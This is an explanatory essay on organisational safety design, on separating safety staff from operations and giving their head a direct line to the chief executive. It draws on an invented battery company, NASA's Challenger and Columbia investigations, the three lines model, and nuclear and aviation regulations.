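# Making a Safety Department Independent of Operations and Giving It a Direct Line to the CEO

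## What the design is and which problem it answers

A company that builds or runs dangerous technology can make its safety department independent by placing the people who look for hazards outside the part of the firm that makes and ships the product. The head of the department reports directly to the chief executive. Accident researchers have recommended versions of this design for the oil industry, and the question of who safety staff should work for also comes up in spaceflight, nuclear power, banking, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence.

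An invented example shows the problem. A company makes refrigerator-sized battery packs that store solar power in the basements of apartment buildings. One safety engineer tests the packs before sale. She reports to the launch manager, who has promised customers the first deliveries on 1 March and will earn a bonus if they go out on time. In January, two of forty packs vent hot gas during a fast-charging test, and the engineer does not know why. She asks for six more weeks of testing, which would delay the deliveries past 1 March.

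Her request goes to the launch manager, because he is her boss. He could have sensible reasons to refuse it. Two failures in forty could come from one bad batch of cells or a fault in the test rig, and he has seen false alarms before. But he also pays for extra tests out of his own budget, writes the engineer's annual review and drafts the weekly report for the vice president for products, who condenses it for the chief executive. By then the report may describe the hot gas only as "minor test issues under review". Nobody has threatened the engineer, but she can work out that a missed launch would hurt her review. The chief executive might have chosen to delay the launch, but never learns that there was a decision to make.

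Production pressure is the pull of schedule, cost and competition on people who also make safety judgements. It acts openly on the launch manager and, through him, on the engineer. In *How to Design a Safety organization*, the safety researcher David Woods describes safety margins eroding as a natural response to this pressure. He writes that people inside the company find the erosion very hard to see because the evidence is subtle and scattered across departments, and looks strong and unambiguous only after an accident. Companies make this worse, he argues, when they split information between departments and cut back cross-checks between teams.

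Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, attributes the problem to reporting lines. According to a thesis by Savitha Balu that examines his argument, he holds that warnings pass up through managers with commercial priorities, any of whom can discount them. Hopkins would therefore give technical experts and safety specialists their own chain of command, so that they can readily take a decision to the chief executive. In remarks published by the trade magazine Safety Solutions, he said that the person at the top of that chain needs the power to impose a way of working on the company and should report to the chief executive.

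Hopkins drew this from his analysis of a refinery disaster. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety*, by Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, draws on three situations inside one oil and gas company and also calls for more centralised safety staff with more independence from business pressure. Hopkins worked on both studies. As case studies, they can show how a warning got lost, but not how often a different structure would have prevented that.

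### Two changes that a company can make separately

Hopkins's remedy is to move the safety function out of operations and give its head a direct line to the chief executive.

Operations is the part of a company that builds, runs or ships the technology, and its managers are responsible for output, cost and schedule. In the battery company, it includes the factory, the launch manager and the vice president for products. The safety function consists of the people whose job is to find hazards, set safety requirements and check that operations meets them. In the battery company, one engineer does all of this work.

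Independence means that operations does not control the safety department's budget, staffing, pay or judgements. A separate office or a separate box on the organisation chart is not enough. If the launch manager still approves a safety engineer's test budget, the engineer is not independent of him, whatever her job title.

A direct line is a reporting relationship in which the head of safety answers to the chief executive with nobody in between. It is mainly used for escalation, which means taking an unresolved safety concern to higher management for a decision. In the battery company, a concern has to go through the launch manager and then the vice president, and either of them can soften it or hold it back. With a direct line, the head of safety can take it straight to the chief executive. Only the head has this line, so a junior engineer in a large safety department still has to persuade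 her own superiors first.

Neither independence from operations nor a direct line to the CEO gives a safety department stop authority, the power to halt work or a release. A head of safety could control her own budget and see the CEO every week, and still only be able to advise against going ahead.

Because the two changes are separate, there are four ways to combine them. The examples all come from the invented battery company.

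| | Head of safety answers to someone below the chief executive | Head of safety answers to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations controls the safety staff** | The engineer works for the launch manager. | The vice president for products takes on the title of head of safety. She reports to the chief executive, and the engineer reports to her. |
| **Operations does not control the safety staff** | A safety department with its own budget reports to the company's chief lawyer. | A safety department with its own budget reports to the chief executive. |

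The vice president who doubles as head of safety has a direct line to the chief executive but isn't independent of operations. She can raise the hot gas at any meeting, but she would be arguing against her own launch. An engineer who reports to the chief lawyer has a weaker conflict of interest, since nobody in operations can cut her pay or her test budget. But the lawyer decides which concerns deserve the chief executive's time, and may present a fire hazard as a question of liability. Only the last arrangement, in which the head of safety has a separate budget and reports directly to the chief executive, is the full design. Companies choose differently among these arrangements. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

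### The three lines model

Auditors and risk managers have a standard vocabulary for dividing up this kind of work. In 2013 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for people who audit their own employer, set out "three lines of defense" against risk. In July 2020 it revised the scheme and dropped the word "defense" because decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protecting against loss (IIA 2020). Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates the idea to the late 1990s or early 2000s, finds a related idea in a 1999 document from international banking supervisors, and says it became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008.

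In the 2020 version, the first line provides the company's products and services and manages the risks that come with them. The second line offers expertise and support on those risks, and monitors and challenges how the first line manages them. The third line, internal audit, gives independent assurance that the rest of the company manages risk as well as it should. It answers to the governing body, usually the board of directors. In the battery company, the launch manager and the factory are the first line, and the safety engineer is the second. An auditor who checked whether the fast-charging tests took place and told the board would be the third.

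The kind of safety department Hopkins wants belongs in the second line, but so does the engineer who reports to the launch manager. The IIA treats the lines as roles rather than departments, and lets a company blend first-line and second-line roles or separate them. It adds that a company can give second-line staff some independence by having them report to the board, and that the law requires this in some places, most notably at regulated financial institutions. Even there, first-line staff remain responsible for managing risk, so a launch manager whose company had an independent safety department would still be responsible for making sure the batteries he sells don't catch fire.

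The IIA also holds that second-line roles "are never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because these specialists contribute to management's own decisions. It defines a chief executive as the most senior individual with responsibility over operations, so a direct line takes a concern past the launch manager and the vice president to the person ultimately responsible for the launch. In this design, independence from operations means independence from everyone below the chief executive. Monitoring and challenge do not include the power to halt a release, so a company has to grant that power separately.

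Schuett reports wide use of the model. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, excluding those who had never heard of it. Among 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, the figure was 88%, and it was 96% at financial institutions. The respondents were all auditors, and the model gives auditors a prominent place. The surveys also measured adoption rather than effect. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none.

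He also collects the complaints against it. Second-line staff can work so closely with the people chasing profit that they adopt the same appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge the first line, and they may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. When several groups are in charge, each can assume that another is handling the problem. Moving safety staff out of operations addresses the first complaint. It does not by itself give them the skill they may lack, and it could make them more dependent on what operations shows them.

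The IIA replaced the 2020 text with a new statement on 8 July 2026 (*Statements of Position*, 2026). Doug Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the new statement keeps the three lines, and that second-line specialists should keep enough organisational separation from the first line to notice patterns and emerging risks. This slightly favours a separate safety department but does not require one.

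In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, Norman Marks readily counts safety as a second-line function under the new wording. He objects that the wording now fits almost any group of experts, including finance and information security, and asks which decision by a board or senior manager the model would change. It may not change any at the battery company, because it provides a name for the engineer's job but no guidance on whether she should work for the launch manager.

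### Auditors, regulators, ethics boards and hotlines

Four other arrangements also put a check on operations, and people easily confuse them with an independent safety department.

Internal audit examines whether the safety department and the rest of the company manage risk properly, and it takes no part in risk decisions. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit and can meet that person without management in the room. The IIA ranks internal audit's assurance above the second line's "irrespective of reporting lines", so a safety department does not become an auditor by reporting to the board. Some of the confusion comes from the word "audit". Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people also use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company runs on itself, which would include the battery engineer's daily checks.

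An outside regulator works for the public and has legal authority. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A company's safety department can examine a design long before there is a product to test, but a chief executive who dislikes its findings can overrule it.

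An advisory ethics board gives opinions on principles and hard cases but does not run the daily tests. Schuett suggests that a company could give such a board some third-line duties, provided the board is organisationally independent of management. The board would then be more like an auditor than a safety department.

A whistleblower hotline lets any employee report a concern outside the normal chain of command. It depends on someone deciding to call, whereas a safety department has staff whose job is to look for hazards. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers. In the battery company, that would let the engineer bypass the launch manager, if she were willing to take the risk.

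## Independence from operations: what it requires, and what NASA learned without it

People whose bosses judge them on schedule and cost are under production pressure, and they give hazards less weight than they otherwise would. Whoever controls the pay and budget of safety staff also influences what they find, even without asking for a particular answer. A company that wants sound judgements about hazards should therefore put its safety staff in a chain of command separate from operations.

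Each step looks obvious in the invented battery company, where the launch manager writes the engineer's annual review, but NASA is a harder test. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. Investigators examined the agency's safety organisation in detail after both accidents. Between the accidents, NASA gave its head of safety a direct line to the top of the agency. After Columbia, it set up a separate chain for technical decisions, and about a year later it began to merge that chain back into its engineering departments.

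### The parts of independence

A company can make its safety staff independent in some ways but not others. The reporting line determines who gives a safety engineer her instructions and hears her concerns first. The budget determines how many tests she can run and how many colleagues she has, and control over hiring and pay determines whose opinion of her affects her career. At the battery company, the engineer could move to a new safety department whose head writes her review, while the launch manager still pays for her hours from his project's budget. He could then fund fewer of her hours the next year, even though he could no longer give her a poor review.

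Independence also depends on who controls the rules a product has to meet. Whoever owns the technical requirements can write and change them. At the battery company, one requirement might be that no pack may vent gas during fast charging. A waiver is formal permission to go ahead with a product that fails a requirement. If the launch manager can grant waivers, he can accept all of the engineer's findings and ship the packs anyway. Refusing a waiver can hold up a launch, but only where a written requirement exists, so it is a narrower power than a general right to halt work.

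### The US nuclear rule

US nuclear regulation requires quality assurance to be independent but doesn't prescribe how a company should arrange this. Quality assurance means checking that people have done safety-related jobs correctly, for example by inspecting or auditing their work. The requirement is in Criterion I of Appendix B to Title 10, Part 50 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50 Appendix B).

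The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2009), quotes the central passage of Appendix B in slides on quality assurance. Checkers need enough authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The full wording, which the motor manufacturer TECO-Westinghouse reproduces, allows for "the many variables" involved and lets a company choose its own organisational structure, provided the checkers keep this freedom. But a plant's licence holder must describe how its programme will satisfy Appendix B and must control any later changes to the programme, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality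 Assurance*.

Much depends on what counts as "sufficient" and on who decides whether cost and safety are opposed. A manager who thinks a hazard is trivial will not see a conflict. A nuclear quality standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reproduced by EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, calls for sufficient independence from cost and schedule whether or not they conflict with safety. It also gives checkers direct access to managers who can act on what they find.

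Criterion I does not mention budgets, pay or waivers, and it covers checking work rather than writing the requirements. In principle, a plant could satisfy it even if the plant manager set the quality department's budget.

### Challenger and the "silent safety program"

On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of Challenger's booster rockets and destroyed the shuttle soon after launch. The day before, staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, had held a teleconference about the launch with their manufacturer, Thiokol.

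The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". Its members had realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call with Thiokol, and none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

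NASA had put many of its safety staff under the people whose work they checked. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, most safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttles for launch. At headquarters, the Chief Engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20. Two of the 20 worked on shuttle reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. At Marshall, the safety and quality workforce shrank while the number of flights grew.

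The commission linked this weakness to specific failures. Engineers found only one case of O-ring trouble in the type of joint that later failed during the first nine shuttle flights, but they found it on more than half the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Nobody plotted the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's quality director, told the commission that his people had the data, and that when someone assembled it properly it "just jumps off the page at you".

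NASA also graded each part by what would happen if it failed. "Criticality 1" meant the loss of the shuttle or its crew, and "Criticality 1R" meant the same but with a backup. The booster joint had been graded Criticality 1 since 1982, yet most of the paperwork on its problems listed it as 1R. Some managers may have wrongly believed it had a working backup. Marshall's records still showed the wrong grade five weeks after the accident.

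The errors reached senior managers. Jesse Moore, then head of space flight, heard at a 1985 review that testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure would reduce the damage to the O-rings. The commission thought the higher pressure had probably caused much of the damage by blowing holes in the putty that shielded the seals. Nobody told Moore that the damage had become frequent just when engineers raised the pressure.

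The commission concluded that a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident, though its members already knew which part had failed. A separate reporting line would have removed the conflict of interest at Marshall, but it would not by itself have made anyone plot the O-ring data, which Marshall's quality staff already had.

### Columbia: a direct line with dependent staff below it

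The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office whose head reported directly to the Administrator, NASA's equivalent of a chief executive. It said the office should be independent of the programmes and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, with enough staff to do that work.

Administrator James Fletcher created the office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA had not done what the commission intended. The new head had no direct authority over safety work at the field centres, and that work still depended on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that NASA had put most of its effort into an independent office at headquarters, while safety offices in the field still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee.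 The auditors called for central funding, but NASA had still not introduced it by the time of the Columbia accident.

In January 2003 a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth. During the flight, engineers on the Debris Assessment Team asked for images of the wing. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have revealed it. They relied on a computer model designed for objects hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Safety staff took part in both the engineers' team and the group of managers running the mission, but they were largely silent.

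The board traced that silence to the way NASA paid for safety. Each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from a centre's safety organisation, so the experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they checked. The shuttle programme manager, who had overall responsibility for the shuttle's safety, had a safety staff of one person.

One official at Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles that spanned the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch and also advised the programme manager on safety. NASA therefore expected him to assess his own work independently. The head of safety in Washington had a line to the Administrator, but much of the information that reached the safety office came through people with overlapping roles like these.

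The shuttle programme also controlled its own technical requirements and the waivers to them. NASA tracked 5,396 hazards on the shuttle, of which 4,222 could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA issued a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical part, so the total does not prove carelessness. But the people who judged whether an old waiver was still acceptable also had a launch schedule to keep. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

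*What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld of MIT, describes a longer decline. NASA built a strong safety programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. By 2003, they write, most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors, though the title remained.

### Testing the argument against the two accidents

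The Rogers Commission described unrelenting pressure from an accelerating flight schedule before the Challenger accident, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described pressure to meet the planned launch date of a section of the International Space Station. It is harder to show that this pressure changed anyone's view of the hazard. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had learned to treat it as a maintenance problem. An engineer with no deadline could have drawn the same conclusion from the same flights.

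In 1983, before the Challenger accident, Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, proposed a change that ended the requirement for centres such as Marshall to report most flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system now that the shuttle had finished its test flights. He seems to have shared the general but mistaken belief that flights had become routine, and a more independent position might not have changed his mind.

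There is less direct evidence that money influences findings. In their chapters on NASA's safety organisation, neither group of investigators names an official who changed a finding to protect a budget. They describe safety staff who were absent or silent and analyses that nobody ran. The Columbia board inferred that cost and schedule pressure could influence safety discussions "easily and unintentionally". The 1990 auditors reported that most of NASA's safety managers thought central funding would make them independent, but managers have their own reasons to want sole control of their budgets.

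At NASA, control of the money seems to have affected how much checking was done more than how honest the checking was. A safety office that can sell fewer hours runs fewer analyses, and its staff then have to argue their case in meetings where, in the board's words, "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability". A separate chain of command would not solve this unless it had its own engineers and money for tests. Staff in a separate department may also hear less about daily work.

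The board argued for a separate chain by comparing NASA with three organisations that had one. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, a programme manager can depart from a requirement only if both the organisation that owns the requirement and the one that verifies compliance approve. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, confirms by formal letter before a launch that it has independently verified the rocket. Air Force launches with this check had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

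These comparisons show that a separate chain can work in dangerous programmes, but they do not isolate its effect. The board picked organisations with good records. The launch figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and military and commercial launches can differ in many ways besides the independent check. Naval Reactors also keeps its director for at least eight years and continually trains its staff on past accidents, including Challenger.

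The Navy example also complicates the case for a separate safety department. At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety. The board stressed that the Navy does not leave safety only to an independent oversight office. It therefore recommended that NASA make both its engineering judgements and its safety staff independent of the programmes.

### NASA's technical authority and why it changed

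The board recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and authority over the shuttle's entire safety organisation. It also called for an independent technical authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would write the shuttle's technical standards, and nobody else could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

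NASA first set up an Engineering and Safety Center to investigate technical problems on request. Government Executive's *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (2004) gave its budget as $45 million and reported that it had handled 49 requests in six months. Some came from individual engineers and senior managers, and at least two were anonymous. By then the centre was receiving requests at a rate of 200 a year and expected to need more money. The centre gave NASA independent expertise but did not control the shuttle's standards.

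In 2005 NASA gave its Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, the authority to set technical requirements and grant or refuse waivers. He delegated it to individual engineers known as technical warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline. They did not report to programme managers, and a central fund paid for their time on this work. Their authority equalled the programme manager's on questions of human safety, and headquarters settled disagreements.

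Some staff disliked the way NASA had introduced the changes. SpaceNews reported that Sharon Thomas, who worked on the space station programme, told agency managers at a 2005 NASA conference that there was "no buy-in at the grassroots level" because staff might not have had a chance to take part.

In early 2006 NASA's new Administrator, Michael Griffin, began to replace the warrant holders. He moved technical authority into the field centres' existing engineering departments, which he kept outside the programmes' chain of command. Under his scheme, programme managers decide how to meet their goals for cost, schedule and performance, but they cannot change the technical requirements for safe operation. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that those requirements will support safe operation, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety office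 certifies that the programme manager has complied.

The table compares the parts of independence before Columbia, in the board's proposal and after Griffin's revision. Pay and budget share a row because, at NASA, control of pay largely followed the budget.

| | Before Columbia | The board's proposal, 2003 | After the 2006 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reporting line** | The head of safety reports to the Administrator but does not command safety staff at the centres. | The headquarters safety office commands all shuttle safety staff. | Technical authority runs through the centres, outside the programmes' chain. |
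| **Budget and pay** | Programmes buy the time of safety staff. | Headquarters funds the technical authority, and the safety office has its own resources. | Programmes do not fund the people who hold technical authority. |
| **Technical requirements** | The shuttle programme controls them. | The technical authority controls them. | Technical authorities control requirements for safe operation, and programmes control mission performance. |
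| **Waivers** | The shuttle programme grants them. | Only the technical authority grants them. | The technical authority that owns a requirement approves waivers to it. |

NASA replaced the warrant system before it could build up a safety record, so the change doesn't prove that a fully separate chain fails. It does show some of the drawbacks. A separate chain needs experts who know the shuttle as well as the programme's staff do, and many of them already worked in the centres' engineering departments. The warrant system added a second structure on top of those departments, and warrant holders relied on "trusted agents" around the agency who had their own jobs and managers. By using the departments themselves, NASA gave each technical decision a clearer owner and no longer had to maintain two engineering hierarchies.

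Griffin's scheme gave up some independence in return, because technical authority belongs partly to the engineers who do the work for the projects. NASA called the scheme's "golden rule" "projects don't check their own work". That holds in the sense that the project manager cannot approve a waiver to a technical authority's requirement, but the person who can may come from the same department as the engineers who designed the part.

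Arguments over who owned what continued after the revision. In 2006 Griffin wrote to staff to correct a belief among some people in the centres' chain that they owned every requirement, including the programmes' goals for their missions.

In *The Role of Governance*, Griffin argues for keeping two chains of command because both sides are biased. Programme managers want to finish on time and within budget, and engineers want to do things perfectly whatever the cost. If one side controls the other, decisions will reflect its bias. This claim is more modest than the argument from production pressure because it does not assume that the checkers are right. It does require someone above both chains to decide when they disagree.

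Before the 2006 shuttle mission STS-121, the programme decided to launch, and the heads of the technical chain appealed because foam might come off part of the fuel tank. The two sides could not agree at lower levels, so the decision went to NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, who let the launch go ahead. The shuttle returned safely. Griffin cites the episode as evidence that the process worked, but he was judging his own system, and one safe flight cannot show that he was right about the foam. The disagreement did reach the Administrator before the launch, whereas during Columbia's last flight, engineers' emails about the foam had not reached even the mission's managers.

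Outside reviewers also saw progress. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2007* (2008) described mission meetings as open and vigorous, with dissenting views welcome. Congress had created the panel after the 1967 fire to advise NASA on safety. The panel was less happy with Constellation, the programme to replace the shuttle, because NASA had drawn up designs and signed contracts before agreeing on a complete set of requirements for carrying people. When the new crew capsule grew too heavy, designers started again from a minimal vehicle, and each safety feature had to "earn its way in". The panel worried that the outcome could depend on how persuasive each feature's advocates were. A technical authority that owns the requirements has little power over a project that starts before they are ready.

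NASA has kept the two chains separate but has moved the point where they meet. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, authority passes from the Administrator to the Chief Engineer and the agency's heads of safety and of health. They delegate it to the centres, usually through the centre director, and programmes do not fund the people who hold it.

Griffin wanted the reporting chains to meet only at the top, but in practice the centre directors and the heads of the programme divisions both reported to the Associate Administrator. Griffin's successor, Charles Bolden, had both groups report directly to him, according to a memo that SpaceNews obtained.

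In May 2026 Administrator Jared Isaacman reorganised NASA to "accelerate mission delivery". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reports that the Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became Chief Engineer. The centre directors still report to him, while the heads of the programme divisions report to Isaacman. The technical and programme chains again meet at the Administrator, but the programmes now have the shorter route to him. Kshatriya, who now passes technical authority down to the engineers, is also NASA's most senior civil servant and has duties well beyond technical standards. If those duties make him answerable for delivery dates, the technical chain will be less independent of schedule than it appears on the organisation chart.

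## The direct line to the chief executive: how concerns travel and what the line can carry

Before the shuttle mission STS-121, NASA's technical staff could take their objection to the Administrator without going through a programme manager. In many companies, a concern reaches the chief executive only after several managers have summarised it, which can weaken it even if none of them wants to hide anything.

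The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this problem structural secrecy. She studied it in a 1996 book on the Challenger accident and later wrote most of a chapter of the Columbia board's report. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes structural secrecy as a lack of communication within the layers of the agency's administration. The Field Guide, an online guide to safety research, traces it to the way an organisation divides its work, which leaves each group with only part of the information and with barriers between it and the other groups and the levels above.

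In the invented battery company, the launch manager might write that two packs failed a charging test, possibly because of a bad batch. The vice president might then shorten this to "minor test issues under review". Both statements are defensible, but neither includes the engineer's request for more testing, which was the only part that called for a decision.

Managers even reversed a concern before NASA's Challenger launch. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Anyone who was told only the company's final position heard the opposite of what its engineers had recommended.

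Hopkins blames managers with commercial priorities for discounting warnings. Vaughan looked beyond schedule pressure to knowledge scattered among separate groups, according to PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government patient safety website. If she is right, concerns would weaken on their way up even in a company with no deadlines, because every summary leaves something out. Such a company would need a shorter route to the chief executive as well as independent safety staff.

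A direct line would not solve another problem Vaughan identified, the "normalization of deviance". Each time the shuttle returned safely despite more O-ring damage than expected, engineers and managers grew more accepting of the damage. A head of safety who has come to accept a hazard in the same way will tell the chief executive that all is well.

### A hundred concerns and four managers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the layers matter. Suppose the battery company has grown and its engineers raise 100 safety concerns a year, 5 serious and 95 trivial. Four managers stand between the engineers and the chief executive. Each passes on 80% of the serious concerns and 30% of the trivial ones. After *n* managers, 5 × 0.8ⁿ serious concerns and 95 × 0.3ⁿ trivial ones remain.

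| Managers passed | Serious concerns left | Trivial concerns left | Serious share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 28.5 | 12% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 27% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 73% |

Of the five serious concerns raised each year, about two get past four managers to the chief executive, along with about one trivial concern. The chief executive sees a short list made up mostly of real problems and has no reason to suspect that three others are missing. Each serious concern has a 41% chance of getting through, and in about one year in fourteen none of them does.

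With a direct line, only the head of safety stands between the engineers and the chief executive. If she filters no better than the other managers, four serious concerns and about 28 trivial ones reach the chief executive. That is twice as many serious concerns as without the line, but they make up only one in eight of the total.

That could leave the company worse off. Suppose the chief executive has time to look properly at ten concerns a year and can't tell from a summary which are serious. Ten chosen at random would include 1.2 serious ones on average, fewer than the two that reached the chief executive through four managers.

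The head of safety therefore has to rank concerns as well as forward them. If her top ten include all four serious ones, the chief executive sees twice as many serious concerns as before. Simply being stricter about what she forwards is much harder, because to send up as few trivial concerns as the four managers did, she would have to reject 99 out of every 100 by herself while still passing on 80% of the serious ones.

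US aviation and transit regulations define safety risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. The battery engineer cannot estimate the likelihood of a fire because she doesn't know why the packs vented gas. But a fire in the basement of an apartment building could kill people, and the first packs go out on 1 March. A head of safety could reasonably put this concern near the top of her list even though it may be a false alarm. A misprinted warning label would be easier to correct and could wait.

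The calculation simplifies how managers behave. They soften concerns as well as drop them, and once one manager has called a problem minor, the next has less reason to pass it on. But some problems are so obviously serious that all four managers would report them, so more concerns could reach the chief executive than the table suggests.

If two supervisors in the safety department screen concerns before its head does, each concern has to pass three people despite the direct line, and about 2.6 of the five serious ones reach the chief executive. Even if the head screens concerns alone, she loses one serious concern in five. The company therefore needs another route for concerns that she or her staff misjudge.

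### What the line is for

The head of safety can use a direct line to the chief executive for routine reports, disputes with operations and emergencies. The line also shows the rest of the company how senior she is. Each use needs its own arrangements beyond a line on the organisation chart.

Routine reporting needs fixed meetings. If the head of safety has to ask for an appointment, the request will cause alarm, and she may put it off until she is certain. At a regular monthly meeting, she could mention the hot gas in January while its cause was still unknown. She could also show the chief executive a trend, such as the growing share of shuttle flights with O-ring damage, before any single event justified a special meeting.

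Disputes with operations need written arguments and replies. In the battery company, the head of safety and the vice president for products would each set out their case, and the chief executive would give a decision with reasons. Neither side would then have to rely on the other's summary, and anyone reviewing the decision later could see what the chief executive knew. The reply also needs a deadline well before the launch. If the chief executive has not answered by 1 March and nobody has the power to hold the packs back, they will ship.

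Monthly meetings and memos are too slow for an emergency, so the head of safety needs a way to reach the chief executive within hours. Both need deputies who can act when they are away. The company should also agree in advance which events justify a call. If the list includes any fire in an installed pack, the head of safety doesn't have to decide in the middle of the night whether calling would be an overreaction.

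The direct line can raise the safety department's standing, but only if the chief executive uses it. A factory manager is more likely to return a call from someone who meets the chief executive every month, and a junior engineer may be more willing to report a hazard to a department that seems to matter. Staff will also notice if the chief executive keeps cancelling the meetings.

All these uses require that the head of safety be able to deliver bad news without losing her job. The chief executive can also create production pressure, and a direct line usually gives control of her career to the person she may have to contradict. A company could appoint her for a long fixed term, like the eight-year term of the director of Naval Reactors. It could also require someone other than the chief executive to approve her dismissal.

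### Airlines and the accountable executive

Aviation rules address who receives the warnings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, wants each company to have an accountable executive. ICAO defines this as a single, identifiable person responsible for the performance of the company's safety management system, its organised way of finding hazards and controlling risks.

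The requirement is in Annex 19 to the international convention on civil aviation. *Safety Accountabilities and Responsibilities*, an article on an aviation website, explains that the annex also requires companies to appoint a safety manager to run the system. A related article, *Safety Manager*, advises small companies not to give this job to someone who directly manages operations. Line managers remain responsible for the safety of their own operations.

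In the United States, the equivalent rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), an authoritative but unofficial online version of the code, the accountable executive must have final authority over operations, control the money and staff that operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety. A warning to this person therefore reaches someone who can pay for a remedy. The rule does not require the accountable executive to be the chief executive, so in a group that owns an airline among other businesses, it could be the head of the airline.

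When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was drafting the rule, several airline associations argued that a safety manager, rather than the accountable executive, should be responsible for putting the system in place. FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015) left the responsibility with the executive so that senior management would be closely involved in overseeing safety.

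The agency was more flexible about who sends the warnings. It had proposed a single safety representative but decided that a team could also do the job, or the accountable executive as a side duty. Part 5 therefore requires the accountable executive to designate enough managers, who must "regularly report" on how the system is working and what needs improvement. When the FAA published the rule, it explained that these managers need enough independence to have direct access to the accountable executive, but the regulation itself does not include those words.

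Part 5 also affects which concerns need to reach the top, because each company must identify the levels of management that can accept a safety risk. If an airline lets local managers accept small risks, they can properly settle a concern about a frayed carpet themselves, and staff know that larger risks must go higher. The company must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal, which gives them a second route if their managers or the safety department misjudge a concern.

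A separate regulation, 14 CFR 119.65, requires US airlines to have a director of safety. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter* lists it as one of five full-time posts, alongside the directors of operations and maintenance, the chief pilot and the chief inspector. The airline must describe the director's duties and authority in its manual. It must also tell the FAA within ten days if the director changes or the post becomes vacant, so the FAA would learn quickly that a director had left, though not necessarily why.

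The regulation does not specify whom the director reports to. The FAA can approve fewer or different posts if an airline shows it can still operate with the highest degree of safety.

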